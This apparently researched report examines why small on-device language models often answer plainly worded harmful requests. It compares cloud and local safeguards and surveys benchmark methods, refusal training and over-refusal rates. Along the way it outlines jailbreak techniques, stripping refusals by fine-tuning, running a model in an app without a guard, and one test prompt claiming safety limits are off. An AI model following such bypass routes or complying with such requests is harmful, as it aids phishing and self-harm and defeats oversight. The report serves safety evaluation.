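# Weak safety filtering in small on-device language models and the risk of misuse without jailbreaking

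## Where safeguards sit in a cloud service and on a device

A small language model writes text in answer to a prompt, as ChatGPT does, but needs little enough memory to run on a phone or laptop. Some of these models answer plainly worded harmful requests that a large cloud service would refuse. This is partly because their training left some of them far less reliable at refusing than others. It is also because a cloud service adds filters, logs and staff around its model, and almost none of these are present when a model runs on someone's own machine.

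Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and the program uses to produce each word. The usual ceiling for "small" is about five billion. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, put the range at 100 million to 5 billion. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion, while Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024), in *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?*, include anything under 20 billion. Hardware techniques have begun to make the boundary less clear by letting larger models run on devices. Apple now has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion that is stored in flash and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The startup PrismML has compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to less than 4 GB for the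 iPhone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* defines a small model by memory instead of parameters, as one that fits in 8 GB after quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Five billion is still a sensible working limit, since Wang and colleagues tested 59 models below it, but their results may not hold for a 20-billion-parameter model that fits on a phone.

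An on-device model runs on the user's own hardware, without using the model maker's servers. The reason people give most often for running a model this way is privacy. *lm-Meter* (2025) points to hospitals, banks and firms with trade secrets, which can keep both the model and the data in-house. *MindGap* (2026) proposes an on-device model for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, partly because the US defence and veterans' departments restrict sending patients' mental health data to outside servers. There are also more everyday reasons. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that Google offers app developers a version of its Gemma 4 model for Pixel phones that responds faster and works without a connection. A local model also costs nothing per question beyond the electricity.

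Models reach devices in two ways. Some come with the operating system or browser. Google's Gemini Nano ships in Chrome, as *As We May Search* (2026) notes, and in high-end Android phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp, according to ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026). For others, the user downloads the weights, an ordinary file, from a public repository such as Hugging Face and opens it in a chat app. Free programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama run the model, and *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes them as fast enough to be practical on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

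### One harmful request in a cloud service

Suppose someone explicitly asks a cloud chatbot for an email that will trick a bank's customers into handing over their passwords. The request's path, described below, is a composite because providers arrange the steps differently and do not publish every detail.

The request may first go through an input filter, usually a guard model, which is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which rents out OpenAI's models to businesses, runs both the prompt and the answer through such classifiers. *Content filtering overview* lists four main harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four severity levels. If a prompt reaches a blocked level, the service returns an error. Fraud is not one of the four categories, so the phishing request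 would quite possibly pass this filter, and the service would have to stop it somewhere else.

The next safeguard is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the provider or an app developer places before the user's words. It can change mid-conversation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer entirely.

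The model then either answers or refuses. Developers use refusal training to teach it, from examples or preferences, to decline harmful requests. Anthropic lists fraudulent content among the things Claude learns to recognise during this training, so this safeguard is the most likely to stop the phishing request.

If the model writes the email, an output filter can still withhold it. Azure returns nothing or cuts the text off where the classifier flags a problem, though if the answer is streamed, the user may already have read some of it. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure sends the answer unfiltered, with an error note for the developer. A newer Anthropic filter runs a lightweight check of Claude's internal activations on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which adds about 1% to the computation overall.

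These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter named Jev, sorts every prompt into four outcomes: the input filter blocked it, the model refused, the output filter blocked the answer, or the user got an answer. On a set of harmless prompts, most of the refusals came from the filter and only a few from the model. A cloud chatbot's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what its model would do alone, and comparing a cloud service's refusal rate with that of a small model without filters means comparing a whole system with one component.

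The remaining steps come after the model answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts, answers and classifier results from its developer interface for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), flagged conversations go to human reviewers, who can close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and contact the police if they see an imminent and credible threat to others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The total includes bans for any breach of the company's terms, even use from an unsupported country, so it isn't a count of harmful requests.

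Last, the provider can fix safeguards that fail. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it would adjust the thresholds. Such a fix reaches every user of the service without anyone having to install anything.

Not every cloud product has the full set of safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulates what vendors document, notes that the guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents enforce only the rules that the app's developer writes, and that much of the company's safety guidance for developers is advisory. Some business customers also get OpenAI's approval to keep their content out of the abuse logs, and then take on responsibility for their users' conduct. Such privacy weakens oversight in the cloud, though less completely than on a device.

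### The same request to a downloaded model

Now the same person opens a chat app on a laptop, loads a downloaded model and types the same sentence. The app adds its system prompt, if it has one, passes the text to the model and prints the output. There is no input filter unless the app's developer added one. Nakka and colleagues note that the standard software libraries for running open models don't screen out unethical requests either. Any record of the exchange stays on the laptop, where its owner can delete it. Wang and colleagues observe that this makes malicious use much harder to trace than in the cloud.

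| Step | Cloud service | Downloaded model in a chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Provider can block the prompt | None, unless the app includes one |
| System prompt | Provider or app developer writes it; provider can add to it | App or user writes it |
| Refusal learned in training | Present | Present |
| Output filter | Provider can withhold or cut off the answer | None, unless the app includes one |
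| Logging | Provider usually keeps prompts and answers for a time | Any record stays with the user |
| Account suspension | Provider can end access | No account with the model's maker |
| Later patching | Reaches all users of the service | Reaches only those who download a new version |

Only the learned refusal is sure to survive the move from a cloud service to a device, because it is part of the weights. The filters belong to the service. For example, when a customer runs a text model from Microsoft's catalogue through its pay-per-use interface, Microsoft by default blocks content of medium severity or worse in its four categories. A copy of the same weights on a laptop has no such filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone may download, states that some developers will have to build extra safeguards to replicate the protections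 of OpenAI's own products, and that OpenAI can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. Both models are larger than the small models defined above, but the same is true of any published weights.

According to the same model card, determined attackers could also remove the refusals trained into the weights by fine-tuning the models, or training them further. This takes some skill, but removing an outer safeguard takes hardly any. If a chat app comes with a guard model, the user can run the same chat model in a different app that has no guard.

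Safeguards are harder to strip from a model built into the operating system than from a downloaded one. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that any script on a Mac with macOS 27 can put questions to Apple's model through a short command. But Apple's licence forbids decompiling and reverse engineering, and Simon respected it, so he could study the model only from outside. The licence will not stop a determined intruder, but it leaves an ordinary owner no sanctioned way to extract the model and run it without whatever checks Apple has placed around it. Built-in and downloaded models can therefore differ in who controls the layers outside the weights, even though they may be the same size and run on the same chip.

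### Direct requests and jailbreaks

The phishing request above is a direct harmful request, meaning that its aim is stated plainly. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get an answthat the model would refuse if asked directly. Besides direct requests, Wang and colleagues tried eleven kinds of jailbreak. In some, software uses the model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely when added to the request. In others, a second language model rewrites the request until a version works. In still others, the conversation starts out harmless and moves towards the goal over several turns.

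Jailbreaking usually requires technical knowledge and always requires persistence. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates into which anyone can paste a question, but a person still has to know that such templates exist, look for one and keep trying when it fails. Someone who gives up at the first refusal won't do this, so whether they get help depends on how the model responds to a direct request. A skilled attacker is much less affected by that response because they have other options, such as jailbreaking a more capable cloud model or fine-tuning an open one so that it no longer refuses.

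Nakka and colleagues build their threat model around the unskilled user. In their scenario, a casual user downloads a compressed model to a phone, discovers that its safeguards are weak or missing, starts asking harmful questions in explicit language, and only then develops malicious intentions. In their demonstrations, two models, Phi-2 and RedPajama-3B, answered requests of this kind. The demonstrations do not test the assumption that easy answers turn a curious person into a malicious one. Weak safeguards are a concern even without that assumption, because some people already have a harmful aim and lack only the skill or patience to get around a refusal.

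### Two kinds of people at risk

Such a person may mean to hurt others, as the phisher does, or may be in distress and at risk of self-harm. Cloud providers treat the two cases differently. In OpenAI's account from August 2025, conversations about planned harm to others go to a specialised team that can ban the user and call the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. ChatGPT directs those users to crisis lines, and classifiers block answers that go against its safety training. Since May 2026, adult users can also name a trusted contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, trained staff review the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. They may then alert the contact without sharing what the user wrote (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

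When the model runs on a device, the phisher avoids the log and the threat of a ban, which matter mainly as deterrents, while the person in distress loses the chance that another human being will notice. OpenAI describes referral to crisis lines as built into the model's behaviour, so the maker of a small model could in principle train it to do the same. Reviewers and trusted contacts would still be missing, because they are not part of the model.

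Trained safety behaviour can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In a cloud service, a classifier may still catch that answer, but a model downloaded without other safeguards has no such check. The privacy of on-device models may also appeal most to someone who wants to talk about suicide without anyone finding out.

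## How refusal is measured and how often small models answer harmful requests

A downloaded model may have no safeguard except the refusals it learned in training, so it matters how often those refusals fail when nobody is trying to bypass them. Researchers measure this by sending the model a list of direct harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Results for the same model can vary widely. One team found that Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 2% of requests, while another found 21%. The teams used different requests and different criteria for harm, which seems to explain the gap.

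### One request, from prompt to percentage

A test starts with a prompt set, which is a fixed list of requests. A program first puts each request, such as the phishing request from the previous section, into the model's chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's turn starts and ends. Requests had this layout during refusal training. Without the markers, the model may continue the request as a piece of text instead of refusing it. Some templates also insert a default system prompt. Wang and colleagues used the template in each model's official documentation. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, also used the models' own templates and added no system prompt.

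The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token at each step. The program can always pick the most likely token, which makes the answer repeatable, or pick at random according to the probabilities, as chat apps commonly do. Both teams turned off random picking, so their results reflect one fixed answer per request. Someone using a chat app can regenerate the answer, and a model that refuses at first may answer on a later try. Wang and colleagues also cut each answer off at 512 tokens, or about 400 words, so they would have missed anything harmful after that point.

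Next, a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge can be a keyword rule, a classifier, a language model or a person. The test's result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ prompts sent

The term "attack success rate" comes from research on jailbreaks. Direct requests involve no attack, so here the number is the rate of harmful compliance. If a model gives harmful answers to 15 of 70 requests, its rate is 15 ÷ 70, or 21.4%. The other 55 answers are not necessarily refusals. Some may be harmless advice, and some from the smallest models are gibberish.

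### What the prompt sets contain

AdvBench, from 2023, has about 500 instructions that directly ask for help with something harmful, and another 500 harmful sentences that a tester tries to make the model reproduce. Some of the instructions closely resemble each other, so researchers with less time often use a selection of 50. StrongREJECT has 313 questions on subjects that AI companies' usage policies forbid. People wrote most of the questions, and the rest come from language models and older collections.

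Do-Not-Answer (2024) is more useful for its classification of risks than for any result reported here. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes the classification as having three levels, with five broad areas, 12 types of harm and 61 specific categories. Besides crime and hate speech, it covers users who treat a chatbot as a human being and people in a mental health crisis, whom a test made up only of requests for criminal help would miss.

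XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that relies on alarming words to identify harmful requests will refuse the harmless ones too.

Wang and colleagues built their main test on a shorter set of 70 questions, five in each of 14 categories taken from companies' usage policies. Seven categories involve crimes or other injuries to people, such as fraud, malware and physical harm, and one is hate speech. The remaining six are political lobbying, pornography, government decisions, financial advice, legal opinions and health consultations. Companies restrict some of these because a chatbot's advice may be wrong or unqualified, although it would be ordinary to ask a lawyer or a bank adviser the same question. An answer counted as harmful in these six categories may therefore break a company's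 policy without injuring anyone.

### Keyword rules and what they count as compliance

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search answers for phrases from a list. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both images and text, uses a typical list. It counts an answer as a refusal if the first 20 characters contain wording such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI". Manual inspection confirmed that the list covered the refusals in that test, but another model may refuse in words that are not on the list.

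A rule like this can recognise refusals fairly well, but it is a mistake to treat every other response as harmful compliance. Yi and colleagues noticed that their small models sometimes produced text unrelated to the request. Rule-based matching found no refusal phrase in this text and counted it as a successful attack, which noticeably inflated the attack success rate, so they switched to a guard model.

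If a model refuses four of ten harmful requests, answers three and responds to the other three with repeated or irrelevant words, its true rate of harmful compliance is 30%. A keyword rule that finds the four refusals and counts everything else as compliance would report 60%.

Some of the highest published unsafe response rates for small models come from Nakka and colleagues, who tested seven models before adding their own filter. They used 50 instructions from AdvBench and 120 from a second collection. On direct requests, the rate was above 80% for three models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5). An answer counted as safe only if Refusal-Judge, a tool from the 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench, identified it as a refusal by matching stock phrases. Every other answer counted as unsafe, whether it gave working instructions for a crime or just a page of repeated words.

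Nakka and colleagues describe the replies as valid answers, and their screenshots show Phi-2 and RedPajama giving relevant answers on several kinds of harm. These are a few chosen cases, so they can't establish how many of the other replies were equally relevant. The figures are good evidence that these three models rarely decline, but they are probably too high as estimates of harmful compliance.

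More capable models can also fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna, which is far more capable than the small models, gave harmful answers to 2.7% of direct harmful requests and explicitly refused 46.0%, so about half of its answers were neither. Counting every answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as unsafe would have given a rate of 54%.

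Keyword rules can also miss harmful answers, because they count a whole answer as a refusal if its opening contains a listed phrase. Wang and colleagues saw several models begin with a refusal and then comply. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, larger Gemma models sometimes opened with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied everything requested.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

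A classifier evaluates the whole answer. Wang and colleagues used the one from HarmBench, an earlier benchmark for jailbreaks. This 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was trained to compare an answer with the request and return 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Its labels matched human judgements in 93.19% of cases. Yi and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to check prompts and answers against a list of hazards. Both classifiers usually label irrelevant text as safe. This solves the main problem with keyword rules but creates a smaller one, because a model can get a good score by failing to understand the question.

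A general language model can also serve as the judge if the researcher gives it written instructions, and it can then return more than a yes or no. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) instructs the judge to label each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Safe compliance covers responses that neither refuse nor do harm, such as one that corrects a false belief in the question. However, the result depends on the choice of judge model and on how the researcher words the labels.

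*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) adds a label for answers that show the model did not understand the prompt. Over 2,100 prompts, Llama 3.2 3B gave safe responses to 70.3%, failed to understand 28.1% and gave harmful answers to 1.4%. A test that labelled answers only as safe or harmful would have counted the misunderstandings as safe. Many of the prompts were deliberately misspelled or encoded, and the smaller models had the most trouble with these, so the figures don't describe plain requests.

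Some low scores, however, appear to reflect refusal rather than inability. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, Gemma-2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the jailbreak. When a jailbreak worked, the model could write structured answers about as specific as those of larger models.

### The largest test of small models

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models from 15 families, released between April 2023 and April 2025. They sent all 70 questions to each model as direct requests and ran the experiment five times. Of the 59 models, 22 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions. The best models gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, and the worst, MobileLLaMA-1.4B, did so 77.1% of the time.

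The table gives the rates for six well-known small models and the two larger models that Wang and colleagues used as baselines. The counts and intervals are derived from the published rates.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers out of 70 | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 10 | 0.143 | 8–24% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 15 | 0.214 | 13–32% |
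| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 16 | 0.229 | 15–34% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 25 | 0.357 | 26–47% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 31 | 0.443 | 33–56% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B v1.0 | 1.1 billion | 50 | 0.714 | 60–81% |
| StableLM-2-12B (baseline) | 12 billion | 13 | 0.186 | 11–29% |
| Qwen3-14B (baseline) | 14 billion | 14 | 0.200 | 12–31% |

The intervals are wide because 70 questions is a small sample. For Llama-3.2-1B, the standard error is the square root of 0.214 × 0.786 ÷ 70, or about 0.049. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives roughly 12% to 31%. The table uses the Wilson method, which works better with small samples and gives 13% to 32%. The five repeated runs don't narrow the range, because a model gives much the same answer each time with randomness switched off, and there are still only 70 different questions. The true uncertainty may be larger, since the five questions within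 a category resemble each other.

The results are too uncertain to rank Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B reliably, but each differs from TinyLlama by far more than chance could explain.

The 37.3% also depends on which models Wang and colleagues counted. Seven of the 59 are successive versions of TinyLlama, and six of those answered more than half of the questions. If only the last version is counted, 17 of 53 models (32%) answered more than half. The 37.3% also counts a model that hardly anyone runs the same as one with millions of downloads, so it doesn't measure the chance that a typical user's model will comply.

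Newer models generally answered fewer harmful questions. Only one of the ten released in 2025, SmolLM2-360M, answered more than half of the questions, compared with 21 of the 49 older models. But a new version can be worse than its predecessor. Qwen3-0.6B answered 35.7% of the questions, up from 12.9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model it succeeded.

Size alone doesn't seem to explain why some small models are less safe than the baselines. StableLM's 1.6-billion-parameter chat model answered 75.7% of the questions, about four times the rate of the 12-billion-parameter version, but Llama-3.2-1B did about as well as both baselines. *Quad-State* found that Mistral 7B, a larger model, gave harmful answers to 91% of unaltered prompts. Training seems to matter more than size, as the next section explains. Both baselines are also open models that Wang and colleagues ran without outside filters, so their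 results don't show how a cloud service would respond.

### A second test with much lower rates

Yi and colleagues reported more reassuring results. They tested 13 small models on five prompt sets: AdvBench, StrongREJECT, the 200 harmful requests in XSTest, the 100 questions in MaliciousInstruct, and DAN, a collection of questions on 13 restricted subjects. Averaged over the five sets, the share of harmful requests answered was below 10% for every Llama, Phi and Qwen model and between 7.6% and 14.5% for the three MiniCPM models. The clear exceptions were TinyLlama at 63.8%, MobileLLaMA at 30.8% and MobiLlama at 21.0%. Llama-3.2-1B had a lower rate (2.0%) than the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 (5.9%). Yi and colleagues concluded that most small models resist direct requests about as well as large ones.

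All 13 models also appear in the study by Wang and colleagues, and each has a higher rate there, if one uses version 1.0 of TinyLlama for the comparison.

| Model | Yi and colleagues, average of five sets | Yi and colleagues, DAN questions only | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 5.4% | 21.4% |
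| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 14.1% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| MobiLlama-1B | 21.0% | 19.2% | 64.3% |
| MobileLLaMA-1.4B | 30.8% | 26.3% | 77.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.8% | 54.1% | 71.4% |

TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama are the three worst models in both studies, though in a different order. The studies differ on how often the better models fail, and a developer deciding whether to add a filter needs to know whether those models fail on one request in 50 or one in five.

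### Why Llama-3.2-1B scores both 2% and 21%

Chance can't explain the difference between the two studies. Yi and colleagues' rate of 1.3% on StrongREJECT corresponds to four harmful answers out of 313, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 3%, well below the other study's 13% to 32%. The generation settings don't look like the main cause either, since both teams used the models' own templates and fixed answers.

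The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Under the same judge, Llama-3.2-1B had rates of 1.0% to 1.3% on four of Yi and colleagues' question sets but 5.4% on the DAN set, which is four to five times as high. The DAN set covers a range of restricted subjects, so it is probably the closest of the five to the questions Wang and colleagues used.

Questions where an answer may be legitimate could raise the measured rate further. Financial advice, legal opinions and health consultations make up 15 of the 70 questions. Llama-3.2-1B probably did not answer all 15 and refuse everything else, although doing so could produce exactly its rate of 21.4%. Wang and colleagues report rates by category only as averages over direct requests and all the jailbreaks, and in those averages health consultations have the lowest rate of any category, at 17.5%. The rates for legal opinions and financial advice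 are 31.3% and 38.2%. The highest rates are for government decisions (60.9%) and illegal activity (60.4%).

Llama-3.2-1B's own averages are a little more suggestive, at 53% for political lobbying and 47% for government decisions, against 22% for illegal activity. If direct requests follow the same pattern, a fair share of its 15 harmful answers broke a usage policy without helping anyone commit a crime. This is still a guess, because each category has only five questions and the averages include jailbreaks.

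That leaves the judge. Even a good classifier can distort a low rate, because it has many safe answers to misread and few harmful ones. If *t* is the true rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

If the HarmBench classifier were wrong 7% of the time in both directions, in line with its 93% agreement with people, a true rate of 2% would be measured as about 9%, and a true rate of 5.4% as about 12%. This is only an illustration, because clear refusals are easy to recognise, so the real errors probably cluster among borderline answers. The 2% and 5.4% figures also come from another judge that may have missed some harm. Still, errors of this size, together with the change of questions, would close about half of the gap.

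The judges also use different criteria. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer fulfills the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the text falls under one of its hazard categories. A persuasive campaign letter could count as harmful under the first but not the second.

Some evidence suggests that the judges differ even on the same questions. Wang and colleagues repeated their direct test on five other prompt sets, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and reported consistently high rates for the weaker group of families, which includes MobiLlama. Yi and colleagues measured only 22.7% for MobiLlama-1B on AdvBench and 30.0% on StrongREJECT, a difference that the choice of prompts can't explain.

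Poor writing by the models may be part of the reason, because one judge may count an answer as harmful that another dismisses as nonsense. Dolly-v2-3B, which Yi and colleagues did not test, answered 75.7% of Wang and colleagues' direct requests harmfully, according to the classifier, but 86% of the three-token sequences in those answers were repeats.

The additional prompt sets strengthen the evidence for the models' ranking. Rates on the 70 questions and on SORRY-Bench, a larger set of 440, correlate at 0.94 for requests involving crimes or injuries and at 0.75 for advice. But Wang and colleagues used the same judge for these comparisons, so agreement between the sets can't show that the judge's threshold is right.

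A more direct check would be to run both judges on the same answers and have people read the cases where the judges disagree. Wang and colleagues have published their questions, code and detailed results, so another team could do this without starting from scratch. Until then, 2% and 21% are best treated as measurements of different things. The 2% figure mostly concerns flagrant requests and a fixed list of hazards, while the 21% figure covers a broader set of policy violations and measures whether the model complied.

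### Why a test needs harmless requests too

A model that refused every request would score 0% on all of these tests but would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

A model that refuses more requests isn't necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares two seven-billion-parameter models, slightly above the usual size limit for small models, on OR-Bench. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests, about seven times Baichuan2-7B's 5.6%. Yet they complied with harmful requests at almost the same rate, 11.7% for Airavata and 13.5% for Baichuan2, each with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points.

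The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the prompt set. Airavata wrongly refused only 1.6% of harmless requests on XSTest, so a developer who ran that test alone would have thought the model unusually well balanced.

The two large studies of small models did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Yi and colleagues used only the harmful requests from XSTest, and Wang and colleagues measured how harmful, varied and fluent the answers were. A model with a low rate of harmful answers in these studies might distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might refuse any request containing an alarming word. The second kind of model might refuse to explain how to recognise a phishing email. It may also do less for safety than its score suggests, because a user who tires of needless refusals can download a more compliant model in minutes.

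### Small models released in 2026

Public test results lag behind model releases. The newest model in Wang and colleagues' study dates from April 2025, although the paper appeared in November 2026. The small models in *SSP-Bench* and the *Quad-State* evaluation, both from autumn 2026, are from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 generations.

*SSP-Bench* found the reverse of the StableLM result in the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model was the safest. The one-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts, compared with 8.6% for the 4-billion model, 15.6% for the 12-billion and 14.5% for the 27-billion. Some of the prompts are not plain requests, however. One includes a statement that the model's safety limits are switched off, followed by a request for help with manipulating a colleague. The smallest model refused, while the largest gave detailed advice. The 6.2% rate is also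 far below the 22.9% that Wang and colleagues measured for the one-billion-parameter model, which is another reason not to compare rates across tests.

The best evidence on Gemma 4, Google's 2026 model family, comes from Google itself. The family includes E2B and E4B, which are small enough for a phone. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google tested the models without safety filters, which is the right way to judge how they behave once downloaded. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. These results are encouraging, but they are relative to earlier models, and no figures seem to be public for how often E2B, E4B or any other small model released in 2026 answers harmful requests made directly.

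## How training decides whether a small model refuses

The longest stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, only teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a request for a phishing email by writing the email. Models learn to refuse in later, much shorter stages. Some makers of small models skipped these stages, and others followed them with training that seems to have made their models less likely to refuse.

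### Learning refusals from examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on pairs of a request and a good answer. For each pair, the training program computes

loss = −log P(answer | request)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the pair. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the answer more likely. If the request is harmful and the answer declines it, refusals become more likely after requests of that kind. If every pair consists of a harmless request and a helpful answer, the model learns to follow instructions, and nothing in the data marks harmful ones as an exception.

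In an early experiment, described in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many refusals a model needs in its training data to learn to refuse harmful requests. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 of these safety examples.

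When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General ability hardly changed, with every version scoring about 77% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

Too many safety examples caused over-refusal. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues got similar results with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and with Falcon 7B, but all three models are above the usual size limit for small models, and the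 experiment does not show whether a one-billion-parameter model needs more examples.

### Learning refusals from comparisons

After SFT, many developers add preference optimization, which trains on comparisons. Each item contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. People or automated scorers decide which answer is better. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and measures how far training has shifted the probability of each answer:

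shift = log P(answer) in the model being trained − log P(answer) in the frozen copy

loss = −log σ(β × (shift of preferred answer − shift of rejected answer))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start both shifts are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal, the rejected answer is a phishing email, and β is 0.1. If training makes the refusal about 150 times more likely and the email 150 times less likely, the shifts are roughly +5 and −5, and the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31.

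DPO makes the answers a developer has labelled better more probable relative to those labelled worse. Its formula has no term for safety, so it strengthens refusals only if the developer has labelled a refusal better than a harmful answer in some of the pairs.

### Two models without refusal training

Much of the early alarm about small models is based on Phi-2 and RedPajama-INCITE-Chat-3B. In tests by Nakka and colleagues, both refused fewer than 20% of direct harmful requests. Their makers' own documents contain a simple explanation.

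Phi-2 is a base model. According to Microsoft Research's launch announcement, *Phi-2*, it had neither instruction fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older form of preference training. In the model card, also titled *Phi-2*, Microsoft says it left the model this way to give researchers a "non-restricted small model" for studying problems such as toxicity, and warns that the model can produce harmful content if explicitly asked. Phi-2 was less prone than Llama-7B to toxic sentences about demographic groups. Microsoft had filtered the web pages in its training data for safety, but removing toxic text from the data does not teach a model to decline a request.

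RedPajama-INCITE-Chat-3B was fine-tuned, but apparently not to teach it to refuse. Together's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) describes three passes over an equal mix of two public datasets, Open Assistant's conversations and Databricks' Dolly 2.0. Some of the conversations may happen to include refusals, but the company mentions no safety examples and no preference stage. Together's model card, *RedPajama-INCITE-Chat-3B-v1*, addresses misuse by prohibiting uses such as phishing scams and making users responsible for using the model ethically.

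The high rates for these two models therefore show how a small model behaves without refusal training, and are not evidence that such training fails at this size. This explanation does not cover InternLM-2.5, the third model above 80%, and it does not make the other two harmless. Hugging Face has counted 911,361 downloads of Phi-2 in one month. Automated programs probably account for many of them, but the model has clearly spread beyond safety researchers.

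Makers have other reasons for doing little refusal training. People must usually write or rank the examples, which is slow and expensive. The training may also make a model less capable. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that small models have little capacity to spare, and they measured some losses after plain refusal training. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 64.6% to 61.9%. Llama-3.2-3B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 66.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three models, lost less than one point on each test.

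Bianchi and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because they mixed the refusals with 20,000 ordinary instructions, while Shi and colleagues appear to have used only harmful requests in this comparison. If that explains the difference, a maker could avoid much of the loss by including ordinary tasks. The cost of computing is a weak reason to skip this training, since Bianchi and colleagues trained their models on two graphics cards.

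### Does small size cause weak refusals?

In the StableLM 2 family, the smaller chat model answered about four times as many direct requests as the larger one, which seems to show that size affects refusal. But other families that Wang and colleagues tested show different patterns.

| Family | Share of direct requests answered harmfully, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| StableLM 2 (chat) | 1.6B: 75.7%; 12B: 18.6% |
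| PhoneLM | 0.5B: 55.7%; 1.5B: 34.3% |
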